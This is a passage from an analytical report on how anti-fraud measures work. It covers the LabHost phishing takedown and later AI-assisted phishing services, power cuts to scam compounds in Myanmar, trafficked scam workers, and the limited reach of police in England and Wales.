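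Fortra also saw phishing volume drop when LabHost had an accidental outage in October 2023. There were no arrests at the time, so the drop supports the view that losing the service reduced phishing. But Fortra has not published a long enough data series to show when, or whether, phishing volume recovered after the 2024 shutdown.

The movement between suppliers is easier to follow. LabHost had overtaken its rival Frappo in early 2023. Just after LabHost's shutdown, Frappo became unstable and temporarily closed its channels, but Fortra could not tell whether a rush of new customers caused this. SheByte, a newcomer, advertised itself as LabHost's successor. It supplied 8 per cent of Interac-branded attacks in May 2024 and 10 per cent in June, peaked in July and then declined for four months. It recovered in December after releasing new pages, and by March 2025 it covered 17 Canadian banks.

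SheByte charges $199 a month, no more than LabHost did, so LabHost's shutdown did not make phishing kits more expensive for its customers, but it may have made them harder to find. Fortra reports that many leading suppliers cut back their marketing and began vetting customers more carefully. This mainly hinders beginners, since an established gang can get somebody to vouch for it. SheByte also says it keeps no logs and has only one developer, which would leave police less evidence to seize.

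Police used LabHost's records to frighten its customers. They sent 700 of the most active ones a personal report, styled like the yearly summaries from music services, showing when the customer had joined, how much they had paid and which organisations they had imitated. Another 1,500 less active customers received written summaries. RIA says many recipients followed the advice to contact the police and confess, but gives no number. Hannes Kelt, the Estonian officer in charge, thinks this approach works best on less experienced criminals.

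Police could easily have tested whether the summaries kept customers off rival services. They could have sent the summaries to a random half of the less active customers, then compared how many in each half turned up on those services. In April 2025, a year after the shutdown, Canada's federal police, the RCMP (2025), announced their first action against LabHost users in the country. The original operation led to 37 arrests, roughly one for every 270 users, so the message was the main consequence for most customers.

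### Phishing services that use AI

Newer services use AI to write the messages and tailor them to each victim. One of them, EvilTokens, sold subscriptions on Telegram for $600 to $1,500. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) reports that its attacks rose by 1,380 per cent in early 2026 compared with the year before. *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud* (Kapko, 2026) reports that it used AI at every stage and stole the tokens that keep people logged in. Microsoft and its partners disrupted the service in September 2026, after it had hit 12,000 accounts. Police arrested two people, according to *Microsoft takes down AI-boosted phishing tool that hit 12,000 accounts* (Fadilpašić, 2026). No figures on phishing after the takedown have appeared yet.

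The other large takedown of 2026 targeted Outsider, an AI-powered phishing service that had used more than a million links. *FBI takes out huge AI-powered phishing service using over a million URLs* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that the FBI seized its servers, Telegram bots and money in June. By early September, *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the kit was still producing pages. The 700 new pages may be a small fraction of its earlier output, but one page can have many links, so the page and link counts are hard to compare.

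AI can help a seller rebuild a seized website, but sellers could already do this quickly. The attack-for-hire services that police seized in May 2023 were typically back online two hours after registering a new address. They lacked customers, who did not follow them to the new address or no longer trusted them. AI does little to restore that trust. It helps new competitors more, because someone with few technical skills can now build a phishing service and offer it to customers whose previous service was shut down.

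### Power cuts and raids on scam compounds

Much investment and romance fraud comes from guarded compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, where hundreds or thousands of people work. A compound is a much larger target than a website, and it needs electricity, an internet connection, a supply of workers and usually the protection of someone powerful.

In February 2025, under foreign and media pressure, Thailand cut off the electricity it supplied to scam compounds just across the border in Myanmar. Levi describes this as situational crime prevention and adds that Thailand could have done it much earlier. The cut raised the effort of running a compound and required no arrests. By May, some compounds had allegedly got round the controls with portable internet equipment and satellite services such as Starlink. Levi doubts that these workarounds would work as well at scale, and suggests that the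 satellite company could disconnect the users if it wanted to. In October 2025 SpaceX, which runs Starlink, said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar.

Militias on the Myanmar side also released about 7,000 people from the compounds in early 2025. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that criminals might be forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to run scams. If the Myanmar figure still held, the militias freed about 6 per cent of the workers there.

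The UN Office on Drugs and Crime reported in April 2025 that, as pressure increased, crime groups were moving into more remote parts of South-East Asia and expanding to other regions, including Africa and the Pacific. Its regional representative, Benedikt Hofmann, gave two reasons: the industry was growing and seeking new places to do business, and the groups were hedging against further disruption. Only the second reason describes displacement. To separate it from growth, researchers would have to show that compounds opened faster elsewhere after a crackdown than before it, which is difficult because criminal groups don't disclose their compounds.

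Moving a compound costs far more than moving a website. The organisers have to find buildings, bring in workers and pay for new protection, and Levi expects that finding corrupt protectors may take time. A raid that only moves the compound may therefore still cut profits for some months. Authorities have also begun to pursue alleged leaders. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the head of a Cambodian conglomerate, with running forced-labour scam compounds, and in January 2026 Cambodia arrested him and sent him to China. His company had denied wrongdoing.

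### When the offender is also a victim

Many of the people who send the messages are forced to do it. Recruiters promise them an ordinary office job, then guards take their passports and beat those who refuse to work or miss their targets. The rational choice view describes the organiser reasonably well, but not a trafficked worker, who risks arrest by working and will be beaten for refusing.

Measures aimed at the workers who send scam messages fail in a compound, because those workers may be held there by force. Warning banners are meant to remove offenders' excuses, but a coerced worker does not need an excuse, and longer prison sentences are unlikely to deter someone who is already captive. Measures that cost the organiser money still work, because the organiser decides whether to continue the business. Giving workers a safe way to escape and testify would raise the organiser's risk,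 but workers have little reason to talk if police treat them as criminals.

AI changes the organiser's calculation. In October 2024, the UN drugs office reported that mentions of deepfakes on the criminal Telegram channels and marketplaces it monitored had risen by more than 600 per cent within months. These mentions include advertising and idle talk, so they indicate interest more than actual use. OpenAI's accounts of scam centres that used ChatGPT are better evidence of use.

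If software can hold the conversations, an organiser needs fewer workers and perhaps no compound. That would spare many people from trafficking, but it would also remove the buildings police can find and the power lines governments can cut. A small team with rented servers could work from an ordinary flat in any country. The compounds still employ large numbers of people, so raids still deprive organisers of resources they cannot quickly replace.

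### How little of fraud the police reach

Levi gives several reasons for doubting that policing can do much more. In England and Wales, about one in seven frauds reaches the police. According to figures to March 2023, police forces received only 2 per cent of recorded frauds for investigation, and 3,904 frauds ended in a charge. That is 0.35 per cent of recorded frauds and 0.05 per cent of the number estimated by the national crime survey.

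These numbers make q tiny. In the earlier illustration, an offender using AI spends about $100 on attempts for each success and takes $1,000, leaving $900. If 0.05 per cent of successes led to a charge, each charge would have to cost the offender $1.8 million to wipe out the profit. If the number of charges doubled, the figure would still be $900,000. These are also averages, and offenders abroad run far less risk than those in Britain. An unpublished City of London Police estimate, which Levi treats with caution, puts three-quarters of suspects outside easy reach.

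More money for policing fraud would have a limited effect. British police now devote 1 to 2 per cent of their resources to fraud, and Levi thinks it highly unlikely that this share will rise much while they also have to deal with violence and public disorder. South Korea has long spent far more on policing fraud and still has serious problems with it. Levi's team studied more than 1,000 reports sent to West Midlands Police for investigation. By the end of 2022, fewer than a tenth had led to a result in court, and police had taken no further action on more than three-quarters.

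Investigators who start early can freeze money before it disappears, as they did with part of the Fideuram money, even if nobody is ever convicted. Police can also act while a fraud is in progress. Under an agreement called the Banking Protocol, British bank staff call them when a customer seems to be withdrawing cash for a scammer. In 2022 banks made 11,643 of these calls, saving £55 million, or about £4,700 per call, and police made almost 200 arrests.
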